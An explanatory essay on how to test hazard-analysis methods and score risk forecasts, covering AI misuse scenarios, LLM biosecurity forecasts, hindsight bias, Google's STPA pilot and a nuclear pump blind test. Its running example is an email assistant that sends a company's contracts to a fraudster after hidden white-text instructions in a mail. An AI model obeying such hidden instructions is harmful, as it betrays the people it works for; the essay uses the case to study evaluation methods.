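It is unclear whether two entries in the table have come true, because their wording is vague. One is the Oxford scenario about terrorists, which mentions drones that carry explosives. Groups such as ISIS and Hamas had already attacked with remote-controlled drones when Brundage and colleagues were writing. The scenario had therefore come true before publication if a drone that keeps itself steady in the air counts as a commercial AI system, but the answer is much less certain if the drone has to choose its own target.

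The UCL entry on disrupting AI-controlled systems has the same problem. In September 2022, attackers sent several dozen drivers for the Russian company Yandex Taxi to the same part of Moscow and caused a traffic jam. The delegates gave gridlock as one example, but they probably had something larger in mind, and readers may disagree about whether the program that assigns taxis is AI.

A forecast with a deadline can be checked only if somebody can recognise the event. Brundage and colleagues cite a survey in which 62% of attendees at a security conference expected attackers to use AI within 12 months. They also point out that investigators often can't tell whether AI, a simpler program or a person produced a wave of fraudulent emails, so the 62% may have been right without anybody being able to show it.

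Most of the scenarios have no real deadline. The Oxford group's five-year limit applied to the technologies it considered, not to when the attacks would happen. The UCL delegates looked 15 years ahead, to 2034, so it is too early to call their driverless vehicle scenario wrong. They expected the barriers and traffic restrictions that stop ordinary vehicles to stop driverless ones too. They may have been right, and terrorists may have drawn the same conclusion.

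A warning can also prevent the event it describes. Brundage and colleagues wanted to describe attacks that were likely "if adequate defenses are not developed". If a government reads the warning and builds the defences, the attack may never happen, and a careless scorer will count a useful scenario as a mistake. When the face-swapping videos drew media attention, Reddit and other websites began removing them. Brundage and colleagues thought this had probably slowed their spread, though nobody can observe what would have happened without the publicity.

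The claim that a warning prevented an attack can excuse any failed prediction, so anyone who makes it should be able to name the measure that the warning led to, and preferably an attempted attack that the measure stopped. Authors can avoid some of these arguments by writing down the conditions at the start. For example, "criminals will impersonate people by video" could become "if banks do not require a second approval for large transfers, a court or police force will report a loss of over €10 million from a faked video call by the end of 2024". The second version is much more likely to turn out false, so it means more if it comes true.

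### Forecasts of biological risk

Numerical forecasts for a fixed date are easier to score. *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025) reported estimates from 46 specialists in biology or biosecurity and 22 "superforecasters", people with a strong record of predicting political events. They estimated the probability that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, whether by accident or on purpose. They then gave a new estimate of this probability for each of 13 capabilities that language models might gain.

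| Condition | Median expert's estimate for 2028 |
|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a test of solving laboratory problems | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make an influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with protection against misuse of the models and compulsory screening of DNA orders | 0.4% |

Participants also predicted when models would reach these levels. For the virology test, the median answer was after 2030. The institute and the research organisation SecureBio then compared models with teams of virologists, and found that OpenAI's o3 had already matched the top team by April 2025, more than five years before the median forecast. According to the institute, models crossed some of the thresholds in the months after participants answered, so the participants misjudged future progress rather than what existing models could do. *AIs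 are expert-level at many virology skills*, an article about the same test, reports that o3 answered 43.8% of the questions correctly, while expert virologists averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities.

The error matters because the baseline depends on it. Take an expert who holds all the median views, and let *p* be the chance that the expert gives to models passing the test by early 2026, the date the question assumed. The baseline is then an average of the risk with and without this ability:

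0.3% = *p* × 1.5% + (1 − *p*) × risk without the ability

The risk without the ability can't be below zero, so *p* can be at most 20%. If that risk is 0.25%, *p* is only 4%. Medians from a group need not obey this formula exactly, but once a model passes the test, the expert in this example should either raise the estimate for 2028 to about 1.5% or admit to having overrated the test's importance.

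A second study suggests that the test may have been a poor guide to what people can do with a model. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the result of an eight-week experiment by the non-profit organisation Active Site. In the experiment, 153 novices tried to complete three basic laboratory tasks. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use language models from mid-2025, some without their usual safeguards.

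| | Internet only | Internet and language models |
|---|---|---|
| Median forecast, superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Median forecast, virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Median forecast, everyone | 12% | 27% |
| Novices who completed all three tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The percentages in the last row correspond to about five people in one group and four in the other, so the experiment could have missed a modest benefit from the models. It also provides little evidence about the stronger models released since. Still, the result clearly surprised most forecasters. Experts overestimated how much models would help a beginner in the laboratory, whereas in the first study they had underestimated how soon a model would pass a difficult test. Virologists did worst, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard the tasks are for a beginner, although Parry and colleagues warn that the groups of forecasters were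 small.

A model had passed the virology test months before these 77 people gave their first estimates, but they had not yet learned the result. They put the risk of a large outbreak in 2028 at 0.3%, the same as the first panel's baseline, with no sign of the fivefold increase that the first panel had expected if a model passed. The comparison is loose because the two panels were different people and the second panel's question also covered outbreaks that cost more than $1 trillion. Of the 65 who answered again after seeing the result, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 did not change it and 9 raised it.

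The outbreak estimates will be almost impossible to score. If 2028 passes without an outbreak, a forecaster who said 0.3% will have given that outcome a probability of 99.7%, and one who said 1.5% will have given it 98.5%. That favours the first forecaster by a factor of only 1.01, and it would take about 190 years without an outbreak to favour the lower estimate by a factor of ten. Short-term questions about tests and experiments are therefore the best available check on such a panel, although someone can predict a test score well and still misjudge the risk of an epidemic.

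### Incident records as a check

A company can compare a new list of hazards with accidents that have already happened elsewhere, rather than wait years for new events. Walsh and Schulker (2025), in *Applications of CAST to Understand and Mitigate Risks in AI Systems*, studied 100 cases from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms and near misses. They identified 7 kinds of loss and 14 hazards in these cases. Injury and property damage were the most common losses, mainly from moving machines that failed to keep a safe distance. In other cases, people lost their freedom or income after a program helped decide on a punishment or a benefit.

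Walsh and Schulker found that none of these losses and hazards was unique to AI, although the unsafe commands and the chains of events behind them may be. A workshop could therefore take most of its first list of losses and hazards from the records, which would leave its experts more time to work out how a new system could cause them. If the group prefers to write its own list first, it can check that list against the 14 hazards afterwards.

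Walsh and Schulker applied CAST (Causal Analysis based on System Theory) to a case in which a health system used a program to choose patients for extra care. CAST is a relative of STPA that starts from an accident and works back through everyone who could have prevented it. The program automatically enrolled patients with the top 3% of risk scores and referred others with above-average scores to a doctor. Researchers later found that the Black patients in the scheme were considerably sicker than the white patients, so other Black patients who needed care had probably missed out.

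The developers had trained the program to predict insurance costs, which they used as a measure of medical need. Some groups use essential medical services less than they need, so their costs are low even when they are ill. The administrators approved the program without knowing how it worked, and nobody received information about its results once it was in use. Doctors made some of the decisions themselves, but they trusted the program and showed a similar bias.

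An STPA group would probably have listed the hazard that a patient in need is not enrolled. It would have been much less likely to find the cause without someone who knew how different groups use medical care, so Walsh and Schulker recommend including such people when a program is designed. Incident records can also miss this kind of harm. Researchers found it here only by comparing patients afterward, and a hospital that never made the comparison would have had no incident to report.

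Accident records can also help with attack scenarios. *Systems-Theoretic and Data-Driven Security Analysis in ML-enabled Medical Devices* (Mitra, Hallajiyan and colleagues, 2025) combines product recalls and reports of harm to patients with public lists of software vulnerabilities. It cites a study in which over 80% of the reported problems with medical devices that use machine learning concerned data collection, such as a missing or false reading. Those were mostly ordinary faults, but an adversary could also send false readings deliberately. The researchers examined 15 devices and judged 11 vulnerable to such an attack, which could cause harm ranging from loss of sight to death.

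The weak point is often a product from another company. One program that looks for eye disease works with a camera that comes with a computer running Windows 7, an old operating system with known vulnerabilities. A workshop that drew only the program in its diagram would miss these vulnerabilities, but a search of public lists of vulnerabilities would find them. Mitra and colleagues found that for more than 65% of the devices American regulators had approved, the manufacturer's public summary described either no security assessment or an inadequate one. Some of these manufacturers may have done more than they published.

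Searching lists of vulnerabilities takes work because many entries are irrelevant. Hallajiyan, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *SAMD*, built a tool that looks up each technology in a device and keeps the ten most recent entries. On average, 63.2% of the vulnerabilities it retrieved were correct. The ten-entry limit keeps the search short, but it could leave out an older weakness in software such as Windows 7.

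Records of a harm also begin only after it has occurred and someone has started counting cases. A workshop in late 2023 could have learned about AI-generated child sexual abuse images by asking the Internet Watch Foundation. Participants in the 2017 and 2019 workshops had no such record to consult and would have had to think of this harm themselves.

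## What happens to a test when participants already know the vulnerability?

Accident records can supply entries for a new hazard list and also seem to offer an easy way to test a method. A researcher picks an accident with a known cause, applies the method to the system as it was before the accident, and checks whether the cause appears in the results. Engineers judge other safeguards similarly. According to Surfing Complexity's *The demon of the gaps*, a common question is how many past incidents a new technology would have prevented.

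The researcher, however, has read the accident report. Suppose the email assistant has already sent a company's contracts to a fraudster because of a line of white text. A team that knows this carries out an STPA and lists "the assistant follows an instruction that the employee cannot see" as a cause. STPA may have found the flaw, as the team reports, but the team could have written the same entry without it because they already knew about the theft.

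Knowing the vulnerability also affects later readers of the analysis. Once they have heard about the white text, it seems easy to find, and they may feel sure that any competent team would have found it.

### How an outcome changes the way people see the evidence

The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff tested this kind of hindsight in 1975. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of the original paper, describes three experiments with Israeli students. In the first, students read about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814, and estimated the probability of four possible outcomes. One group read only the description. Four other groups also read a sentence saying which outcome had really happened, but each group was given a different outcome, so three of the four read something false. The table shows the average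 estimates from one version, with 20 students in each group.

| Outcome | Students who did not know the outcome | Students told that this outcome had happened |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

Fischhoff ran six versions with four different events, which gave 24 such comparisons. Students told of an outcome gave it a higher probability in all 24, by 10.8 percentage points on average.

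In the second experiment, 80 students learned an outcome and were then asked to answer as if they did not know it. Their estimates for that outcome were still 9.2 points too high. In the third, 94 students guessed how other students who did not know the outcome had answered. Among the 94, those who knew the outcome guessed 8.7 points higher than those who did not. Asking people to disregard the outcome therefore made little difference, so an analyst who promises to set aside what she knows about an accident may not be able to.

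Students' beliefs about the outcome also changed which facts they considered important. The description of the war mentioned that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". Students who believed the British had won rated this fact's relevance at 5.8 on a seven-point scale, while those who believed the Gurkhas had won rated it at 4.1. An analyst who knows about the white text may similarly examine the arrow from the incoming mail to the assistant closely and pay less attention to the arrow to the calendar.

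A researcher can't easily find out afterwards how much the participants already knew. Fischhoff describes a study in which students predicted what would happen on President Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union in 1972. Weeks or months later, if they believed an event had happened, they remembered giving it a higher probability than they had. An engineer who says after a theft that she had always suspected the mail filter may sincerely misremember what she thought.

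Attempts to repeat the 1975 experiments have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, a record of replications, lists three. Chen and colleagues (2021) repeated the second experiment with 890 participants and found the bias again. The other two attempts failed, and Seda and colleagues (2025) concluded that the original experiment is hard to replicate. Ten points is therefore unsuitable as a standard correction for hindsight, particularly because the original students judged wars and patients rather than hazards.

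### The curse of knowledge

An examiner who scores a method has to judge what a team that didn't know the answer would have noticed. Camerer, Loewenstein and Weber (1989), in *The Curse of Knowledge in Economic Settings*, studied a similar task. Fifty-one business students read reports on eight companies and predicted each company's earnings per share for 1980. Other students then read the same reports with the actual 1980 earnings included and guessed the first group's average prediction. They earned money for accurate guesses, so they had a reason to ignore the actual earnings.

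The informed students could not ignore the actual earnings when they guessed what the first group had predicted. The researchers measured this bias by dividing the distance from the first group's average to the guess by the distance from that average to the actual earnings. A bias of 0 means that the student ignored the actual earnings, and 1 means that the student assumed everyone knew them. If the first group predicted $3.00 on average, the company earned $4.00 and an informed student guessed $3.40, the bias would be 0.40 ÷ 1.00 = 0.4. The informed students' average bias was above 0 for every company.

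Learning the right answer after each guess did not reduce the bias. It was about half as large among students who traded assets whose value depended on the first group's predictions, partly because the less biased traders were slightly more active. Another 31 students guessed the first group's predictions without seeing the actual earnings, and their guesses showed no bias.

Diamond Shamrock, one of the companies, is an example of how the bias might arise. It earned $3.37 per share in 1979 and $3.66 in 1980. Its report mentioned that an acquisition had reduced the 1979 figure by about 30 cents and would matter less in 1980. A reader who knows the 1980 figure sees that this effect accounts for almost the whole increase, and can easily assume that the first group saw it too, even though for them it was mentioned in one sentence among many.

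An examiner who knows the flaw is in the same position as the informed students, and so is a facilitator who thinks a hint is too small to matter. Professionals are probably affected too. Camerer and colleagues cite a study in which public discussions of medical cases made doctors think the diseases had been easier to diagnose than they were.

### How the answer gets into an analysis

Entropic Thoughts' blog post *AWS DynamoDB Outage Analysis* shows several of the routes. It applies STPA to the system that tells other computers where to find DynamoDB, a database run by Amazon's cloud computing service, AWS. A program called the Planner writes plans for directing traffic, and three copies of another program, the Enactor, put the plans into effect and delete old ones. Before the outage, one Enactor fell behind and replaced a newer plan with an old one. A second Enactor then deleted that plan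 because it was old, although it was now active. The database's address disappeared, and no Enactor could put a new plan in place.

The blogger had read AWS's account of the outage before starting. The analysis followed the four usual steps of STPA, and the blogger concluded that it had uncovered every contributing cause and could have prevented the outage. The blogger also warns against hindsight bias and says where the analysis takes shortcuts, so readers can see how knowing the causes in advance could have influenced the result.

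The analysis covers only the components that contributed to the outage. The blogger avoided a wider hazard, that users cannot look up the database's address, because it would have brought in other systems and made the article less coherent. A team working before the outage would not have known which systems it could safely leave out.

The blogger had no access to AWS's designs and reconstructed the diagram partly from the timeline of the outage. As a result, the diagram includes a command that lets the Enactors delete any plan, including the active one. That command is very nearly the flaw itself. The blogger replies that AWS's own engineers could have drawn the diagram without the timeline. They could have, but if they believed that the clean-up removed only outdated plans, they might have labelled the command "delete old plans", which would have made the danger much harder to see.

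Knowledge of the outage also influenced the choice of hazards. One of the two is that the storage for plans is nearly full. The blogger admits this is too detailed for an STPA hazard but includes it because it played a part in the outage.

The next choice is which branches to pursue. The blogger lists 13 unsafe control actions, leaves two of them to the reader, and several times assumes that AWS's engineers have already dealt with a problem, such as a failed network link, but doesn't assume this about deleting the active plan. The blogger argues that leaving out branches known to be harmless improves precision without exaggerating recall, because a full analysis would also reach the fatal branch. This would be right for a team with unlimited time, but a real team has to decide which problems somebody has probably dealt with, and a clean-up that deletes only very old plans sounds like one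 of them.

A team that already knows the flaw can keep looking until it finds it, whereas an uninformed team stops when it runs out of time or ideas. But the blogger also listed six other problems that might cause a future outage. These are better evidence of what STPA can add because the outage had not revealed them.

A workshop facilitator can give away the answer without meaning to. Suppose the facilitator knows about the white text and the participants do not. When they reach the incoming mail, the facilitator asks, "Can the employee see everything that the assistant reads?" The question is fair, but the facilitator might not ask anything as specific about the calendar, so participants could guess that the vulnerability is in the mail. A pause, or a request to "say more about that", can have the same effect.

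Finally, somebody has to decide whether an entry matches the flaw, and an examiner who accepts questions and near misses as findings can make almost any method look successful. The blogger asks why an Enactor might fail to activate a plan when none is active, recognises this failure from the timeline, and counts the question as a discovery. The blogger does not explain how the failure would happen, but is confident that AWS's engineers would have worked it out once they had asked. In the summary, the blogger also credits the analysis with finding that the Enactors can act on an outdated check, which was central to the outage, but the step-by-step part works out this problem only for the Planner.

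A language model with the outage report in its training data would have the same advantage as the blogger, even if nobody mentioned the outage in the prompt.

### The arithmetic of an informed test

Let *m* be the probability that a method leads an uninformed team to the flaw, and *a* the probability that an informed team would write the flaw down anyway, with any method or none. If the two are independent, an informed team using the method reports the flaw with probability:

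*m* + (1 − *m*) × *a*

The team finds the flaw by using the method in a share *m* of cases. In the remaining 1 − *m*, the team still reports the flaw if it would have done so from memory. The table shows the results for three methods.

| | Useless method (*m* = 0) | Modest method (*m* = 0.3) | Good method (*m* = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody knows the flaw (*a* = 0) | 0% | 30% | 60% |
| Half would write it down anyway (*a* = 0.5) | 50% | 65% | 80% |
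| Most would write it down anyway (*a* = 0.8) | 80% | 86% | 92% |
| Nearly all would (*a* = 0.95) | 95% | 96.5% | 98% |

With *a* = 0.8, a useless method scores 80% and the modest one 86%. The modest method adds only 6 points instead of 30 because it can help only the fifth of teams that would otherwise have left the flaw out. With ten informed teams, the researcher would expect 8 reports of the flaw from the useless method and 8.6 from the modest one. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, a researcher would need about 600 teams per method. The study in which students used STRIDE had 14 teams in total.

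A single success is even weaker evidence that a method works. Suppose a manager thinks a method is equally likely to be useless or modestly effective. An informed team would report the flaw with probability 0.86 using the modest method and 0.80 using the useless one, so one success would raise the chance that the method is the modest one from 50% to 0.86 ÷ (0.86 + 0.80), or 52%. A failure would be more informative and would lower the chance to 0.14 ÷ (0.14 + 0.20), or 41%. Now suppose an uninformed team would find the flaw 10% of the time through ordinary experience. It would report the flaw with probability 0.37 using the modest method and 0.10 using the useless one, so one success would raise the chance from 50% to 79%.

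Correcting an informed score requires a value for *a*, which nobody knows. If informed teams report the flaw 86% of the time and *a* is 0.8, then *m* is (0.86 − 0.80) ÷ (1 − 0.80) = 0.3. But *m* is only 0.07 if *a* is 0.85, and 0.44 if *a* is 0.75. A guess about *a* would have to be unusually accurate to be useful, and the experiments on hindsight suggest that people who know the answer guess badly.

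Independence is also an assumption. The teams that would leave out a known flaw may be the careless ones, and a method may not help them either. The modest method could score as low as 80%, the same as the useless one, if it works only for teams that would have reported the flaw anyway. It could score as high as 100% if it works for every team that would have left the flaw out.

### Google's pilot

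Mylius cites a trial of STPA at Google as evidence that the method produces useful results quickly. Two engineers working part-time for five months identified defects. Finding these earlier "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents", according to a 2021 report by Tim Falzone of Google and John Thomas, who co-wrote the STPA handbook.

How much we can learn about STPA from this depends on what the two engineers knew about the four incidents. Mylius does not report what they knew, and it is not in Google's main articles on its use of STPA. The incidents had evidently happened by the time of the report, since the claim is about what an earlier analysis would have prevented. When Mylius quotes the sentence a second time, it reads "at least 4 other major incidents". If "other" was in the original, the engineers may have started from an incident they already knew about and found connections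 to four more.

Google writes detailed reviews of its outages, so the engineers could probably have read about all of them. If they had, the pilot was an informed test and *a* was high. If they worked only from the design, and someone else later compared their list with the incident records, the pilot was close to a blind test. The public accounts are consistent with both, so the four incidents can't count as evidence that uninformed engineers would have found the defects.

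A better-documented case from the same year has a similar gap. Google gives its internal services quotas of computing capacity, and a program lowers the quota of any service that consistently uses less than its share. In 2021, this program received a false figure for one critical service and scheduled a cut to far below what the service needed. The program waited several weeks before making the cut so that people could object, but nobody was told about it, and the result was a serious outage. Google presents this as an example of STPA and says that the scenario with the false figure "quickly jumped out" during the analysis. It does not say whether the analysis took place before the outage or after it, when almost anyone would have noticed the scenario.

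Google has used STPA on outages that had already happened. Holthaus mentions several in *Teaching a new way to prevent outages at Google*, in which people had received false information or none. This is a fine way to learn from an outage, although Google describes STPA as its method for looking forward and CAST as its method for looking back. It is a problem only when people treat an analysis of a past outage as evidence of foresight.

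Finding a defect in time prevents an incident only if somebody picks it out of the list and repairs it, and the repair works. Suppose, for illustration, that an uninformed team has a 30% chance of finding each of four defects, the company repairs half of the defects on the list, and 80% of the repairs work. The chance of preventing each incident is then 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 12%, so the company should expect to prevent about half an incident out of four. The steps after discovery matter in practice too. In the quota outage, there were indicators of the coming cut for 30 days and no engineer was monitoring them, according to Holthaus's account of what appears to be the same event.

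Google makes other claims that avoid part of the problem. It reports finding hundreds of scenarios before they led to an outage, with each analysis taking an engineer a few weeks. Theo Klein (2025), in *Mapping a Better Future with STPA*, says his team at Google prevented major incidents by using the method during design. These flaws had not caused an outage, so nobody could have learned of them that way. But the engineers may have known about some of them already, and it is uncertain whether the flaws would ever have caused an outage.

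Slides from a Google talk (2025) separate flaws that engineers fixed before any incident from additional flaws they found after one. The additional flaws are better evidence for STPA than a cause everyone already knew, but engineers might have found some of them without STPA by looking again at the same part of the system.

### What an informed test can show

An informed test can show that a method can record a flaw. The AWS analysis shows that "an Enactor deletes the active plan" fits naturally into a table of unsafe control actions. This is useful because not every method has a place for every flaw. No part broke in the Mars Polar Lander accident, so a team listing only broken parts would have had nowhere to write down the cause, even if it had known it.

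Researchers can also compare methods on a known accident to see what each one brings out. Underwood (2013), in *Examining the Systemic Accident Analysis Research-Practice Gap*, did this with the derailment of a passenger train at Grayrigg in England. He used one method based on the popular Swiss cheese model, which pictures an accident as a path through holes in successive layers of defence, and two based on systems theory. He concluded that the Swiss cheese model could also support an analysis of the whole system. A known accident was reasonable here because he was testing how well each method could describe the causes, not whether it would have revealed them. Knowing what happened would also not spoil a test of how usable a method is. In a separate study of that kind, six trainee investigators analysed a simulated accident with STAMP, the theory behind STPA, and the results suggested that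 it did not yet meet investigators' needs for ease of use and clear diagrams.

But a method can express a flaw without helping anyone find it, just as a blank sheet of paper can. To claim that a team would have found the white text, a researcher needs to know how often people who haven't been told about it find it with the method and how often without it. For this reason, researchers in the nuclear industry kept the answer from the analysts in a blind test, which the next section describes.

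### Real teams have insiders too

One reply is that companies never hold a workshop with people who know nothing. Klein, Barroso and Holtaus (2026), in *STPA for Software Workshop*, write that site reliability engineers, who keep large software systems running, know some of the flaws in those systems and may have a sense of where to find more. A company would learn little about its own workshops from a test that excludes such people.

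The reply is right that participants should know the system, but problems arise when they also know which flaw the examiner will score. A company could test its method with experienced engineers from another department who know how such assistants work but have not heard about the theft.

A method can also have a benefit that a test with outsiders would miss. One engineer may know about a flaw but never have mentioned it, because nobody asked or because it seemed to be another team's job. A method that gets her to mention it has helped the company without discovering anything. Suppose insiders would list a known flaw 50% of the time in an ordinary meeting and 90% of the time with STPA. The 40-point difference is a real advantage, and a researcher can measure it by comparing insiders who use the method with insiders who do not. The 90% alone would not show this advantage, or that STPA helps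 with flaws that nobody in the company knows about, which are the kind Klein and colleagues offer to find.

### When knowledge lowers the score

Knowing about the flaw can also make a team less likely to report it, which the formula does not account for. Participants may leave the flaw out because it seems too obvious, because somebody has already promised to repair it, or because they think using what they know would be unfair. If informed teams suppress the flaw 30% of the time for these reasons, a good method can appear worse with informed teams than with uninformed ones. With *m* = 0.7 and *a* = 0.2, uninformed teams would report the flaw 70% of the time, and informed teams 0.7 × (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.2) = 53% of the time.

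The curse of knowledge can have a similar effect. Camerer and colleagues point out that experts overestimate how widely others share their knowledge, so they struggle to pass it on. An engineer might write only "the usual filter problem" in the table, assuming everyone knows what that means. An examiner from outside the company would probably count that entry as a miss.

People who know a system well can also overlook whole parts of it. Holthaus reports that most software developers design commands carefully but spend less time, if any, on feedback. When Google's STPA specialists drew one system with the people who knew it best, they immediately noticed that one program lacked information it needed to make decisions. Knowing about a flaw may make this worse, because a team that spends its morning on the white text has less time for the log that a supplier's staff can read. The team would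 then score higher on the known flaw but find a smaller share of the rest.

An informed team's failure can therefore have several explanations, but it still deserves attention. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues presumably knew the OWASP list when they compared three methods for AI systems, since they had chosen it as their answer key. They still found no match in any method's results for five of the nine applicable risks. They were probably trying to record only what each method produced, so their *a* may have been low. But if analysts who know the answers cannot get them from a method, an ordinary team is unlikely to do better.

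## How can a method's ability to find vulnerabilities be tested fairly?

In the early 2010s, an engineer gave two STPA specialists the diagram of a nuclear plant's emergency cooling system without telling them that the system had once failed, or how. Within days, they sent back a list that he judged to contain the cause. This test avoids the main weakness of Google's pilot, in which the engineers may have read about the incidents beforehand. But it is only one success, and nobody tried to find the flaw without STPA under the same conditions.

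### The pump that switched itself off

The engineer, Bruce Geddes, was working with the Electric Power Research Institute, a research organisation for power companies. He described the test to a committee of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), and the transcript is *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems* (2013).

In an emergency, the system uses steam to spin a turbine, which drives a pump that sends water to the reactor. During a routine test at an American plant, operators pressed the start button and the system shut itself off. They tried two or three times with the same result. The sequence was as follows:

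1. The valve that admits steam was closed but leaking, so the turbine was already turning at about 700 revolutions per minute (rpm). The control room displayed the flow of water but not the turbine's speed, so the operators didn't know.
2. A second valve, the governor valve, regulates the turbine's speed. It should have been closed before the start, but the controller resets it only when the turbine is nearly at rest, so it was wide open.
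3. When the operators pressed the button, the steam valve began to open. At 17% open, a switch sends the controller an "enable" signal, which confirms that somebody wants the turbine to run.
4. The controller closes the governor valve if the turbine reaches 1,000 rpm without this signal, to protect the turbine. From rest, the signal always arrives first. This time the turbine had a head start and reached 1,000 rpm first.

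Geddes told the committee that everything had behaved exactly as designed. Committee member Dennis Bley replied, "Except for the steam admission valve." John Thomas of MIT, one of the two specialists, answered that the designers knew valves leak, and that the surprise was that the control logic shut the pump off when one did. Both points are fair. Bley's affects the comparison with other methods because an FMEA would ordinarily include a leaking valve, and an analyst who followed its effects far enough might have found the same flaw.

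Thomas and his MIT colleague Blandine Antoine received only a block diagram. About three days later, they had a list of things that could make the system misbehave. Geddes saw the cause on it and told them to stop. Thomas, in *Digital I&C Lessons learned across industries*, later published an extract from the list under the heading "STPA identified the problem". It matches the event only in part:

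| | What happened | What the published entry describes |
|---|---|---|
| Command | The controller closed the governor valve | The controller opens the governor valve further |
| Circumstances | The operators wanted water, and the turbine was already turning | There is an accident, and the turbine is too fast |
| Cause | The turbine reached 1,000 rpm before the enable signal arrived | Among others, the enable signal arrives too late, for example because the steam valve opens slowly |

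The late signal is central to the real cause, and an engineer who investigated it could well have discovered the rest. But the extract mentions neither a leak nor a turbine already turning, and the valve moves in the opposite direction. The full list may have contained a closer match. Geddes also recalled Thomas telling him that engineers were wrong to assume that valves behave as drawn, but it is unclear whether Thomas said this before or after learning the answer. Geddes already knew the answer when he decided what counted as finding it.

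The search was also narrower than in an ordinary analysis. The diagram covered only the system that had failed, and the published example examines one of its four commands. The choice of command was a hint if the person who made it already knew the answer.

In 2018, Thomas told the NRC that the institute had given this example to "a couple of students with virtually no experience" about three years earlier, and that they had found the flaw in less than a week of part-time work. In the 2013 account, the analysts were Antoine and Thomas himself, who had already presented STPA at a workshop and taught it to Geddes. Unless there was a second test on the same event, the later version makes the analysts sound much less expert than they were. Their success is weak evidence of what an ordinary team would find, because they already knew STPA, though they may have been new to nuclear plants.

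### Did only STPA find the cause?

Leveson and Thomas write in the STPA handbook that, in some cases where analysts did not know about an accident, only STPA found its cause. Teikari's Finnish review, *Hazard analysis methods of digital I&C systems* (2014), says the same about the institute's comparison, but its source was an introduction to STPA by Leveson and others, so it is not independent confirmation. The review also says that one weakness of STPA is that it has seldom been applied without Leveson or her students being involved.

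Analysts using other methods did not have the same chance to find the flaw, so the claim that "only STPA" found it is less impressive. Geddes told the committee that neither an FMEA nor a fault tree would show why the pump had stopped. But his colleague Dave Blanchard explained that the fault tree for this system ended at the equipment that the controller operates, and that another method was used from there. That tree could not include a flaw in the controller's logic, though a longer one might.

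The institute's HAZOP example involved a different system, which supplies cooling water to a plant's condenser. Technicians replacing a failed communication module had dropped a screw, which short-circuited the board behind it and disabled a second module. Two pumps stopped and the plant shut down. Geddes's team already knew what had happened when it tried HAZOP "to see if another method might find" the event. Led by a trained facilitator, the team went through the method at least twice before identifying the failed board. The team's FMEA had left the board out, although the people who wrote it had about 30 years' experience. Geddes said they could and should have included it.

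The institute's STPA analysts passed a blind test on one system, and its HAZOP team passed an informed test on another, so nobody can rank the two methods from these results. The fault tree for the condenser system also unexpectedly showed that losing certain pairs of control components was enough to stop the plant, despite all the spare pumps.

The institute's own conclusion was more modest than the handbook's. Williams and Clark (2019), in *Using Systems Theoretic Perspectives for Risk-Informed Cyber Hazard Analysis*, report that the institute found no single method adequate for digital systems, so they combined STPA with fault trees. In their example, an ordinary fault tree gave 36 combinations of events that would disable a plant's water supply to its steam generators. Adding unsafe commands from STPA raised the number to 256. Adding possible events to a tree always creates more combinations,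 so the increase does not show how many of the extra 220 could really happen. More usefully, 8 of the 18 digital components appeared in none of the combinations, so the plant could spend its security budget on the other 10.

The two conclusions are compatible if the handbook means only that STPA can reveal causes that other analysts miss, but they conflict if a company takes it as a reason to drop the other methods. Leveson (2026) still argues in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* that HAZOP and fault trees rest on assumptions about the causes of accidents that are no longer complete. It is reasonable to predict from this that users of those methods will overlook some causes, but worked examples can't confirm the prediction. Thomas (2020), for example, compared four methods on a cooling system and warned his audience that he had selected the STPA results to show the differences.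 A longer list of hazards isn't enough to confirm it either. Teikari describes a thesis in which STPA revealed more hazards in a Canadian reactor's shutdown system than an earlier FMEA had, but none of the additional ones was particularly significant.

### What one success can prove

Suppose a method leads analysts to a certain kind of flaw with probability *p*. In *n* independent tests, they find the flaw every time with probability *pⁿ*. A statistician can rule out values of *p* that would make such a perfect record very unlikely, by convention less than 5% likely. The lowest value that survives is the solution of *pⁿ* = 0.05:

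lower bound = 0.05^(1/*n*)

| Result | 95% lower bound on the detection rate |
|---|---|
| 1 find in 1 trial | 5% |
| 2 in 2 | 22% |
| 3 in 3 | 37% |
| 10 in 10 | 74% |
| 59 in 59 | 95% |

The one success with the cooling pump therefore doesn't rule out a method that works only 5% of the time, though it doesn't make that rate likely. A single miss in 10 trials lowers the bound from 74% to 61%.

The calculation assumes that every trial is counted, including the failures. Suppose ten companies each ran one blind test of a method with a detection rate of 5%. The chance of at least one success would be 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, and any company that succeeded would be more likely than the others to present its result publicly.

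The trials also have to be independent. In *Investigation of the Use of System-Theoretic Process Analysis at the NRC*, Thomas, Birla and colleagues (2021) taught STPA to 59 NRC staff members. In the workshops, they randomly assigned participants to groups of two to eight and gave them descriptions of two real nuclear systems. They revealed the known flaws only after the groups had handed in their results. All groups found real flaws, and groups of about four or more were the most consistent.

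This is better evidence than the cooling pump case, because many of these people were new to STPA. But it provides only two trials of how often STPA would reveal the flaws in a new system, because the participants worked in groups and all the groups studied the same two systems. If a flaw is easy to spot, every group will spot it. Two successful trials put the lower bound on the detection rate at 22%. Counting the 59 successful participants as separate trials would wrongly raise it to 95%.

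In *We Fixed the Scorer First* (2026), a study of AI code review, a change in procedure caused no planted defects to be lost in 24 comparisons, but these came from only 8 cases. Treating the 24 comparisons as independent gives a lower bound of 88% on the share of defects that would survive the change, while counting the 8 cases gives 69%. The researchers declined to cite a bound on their error rate that ignored this clustering.

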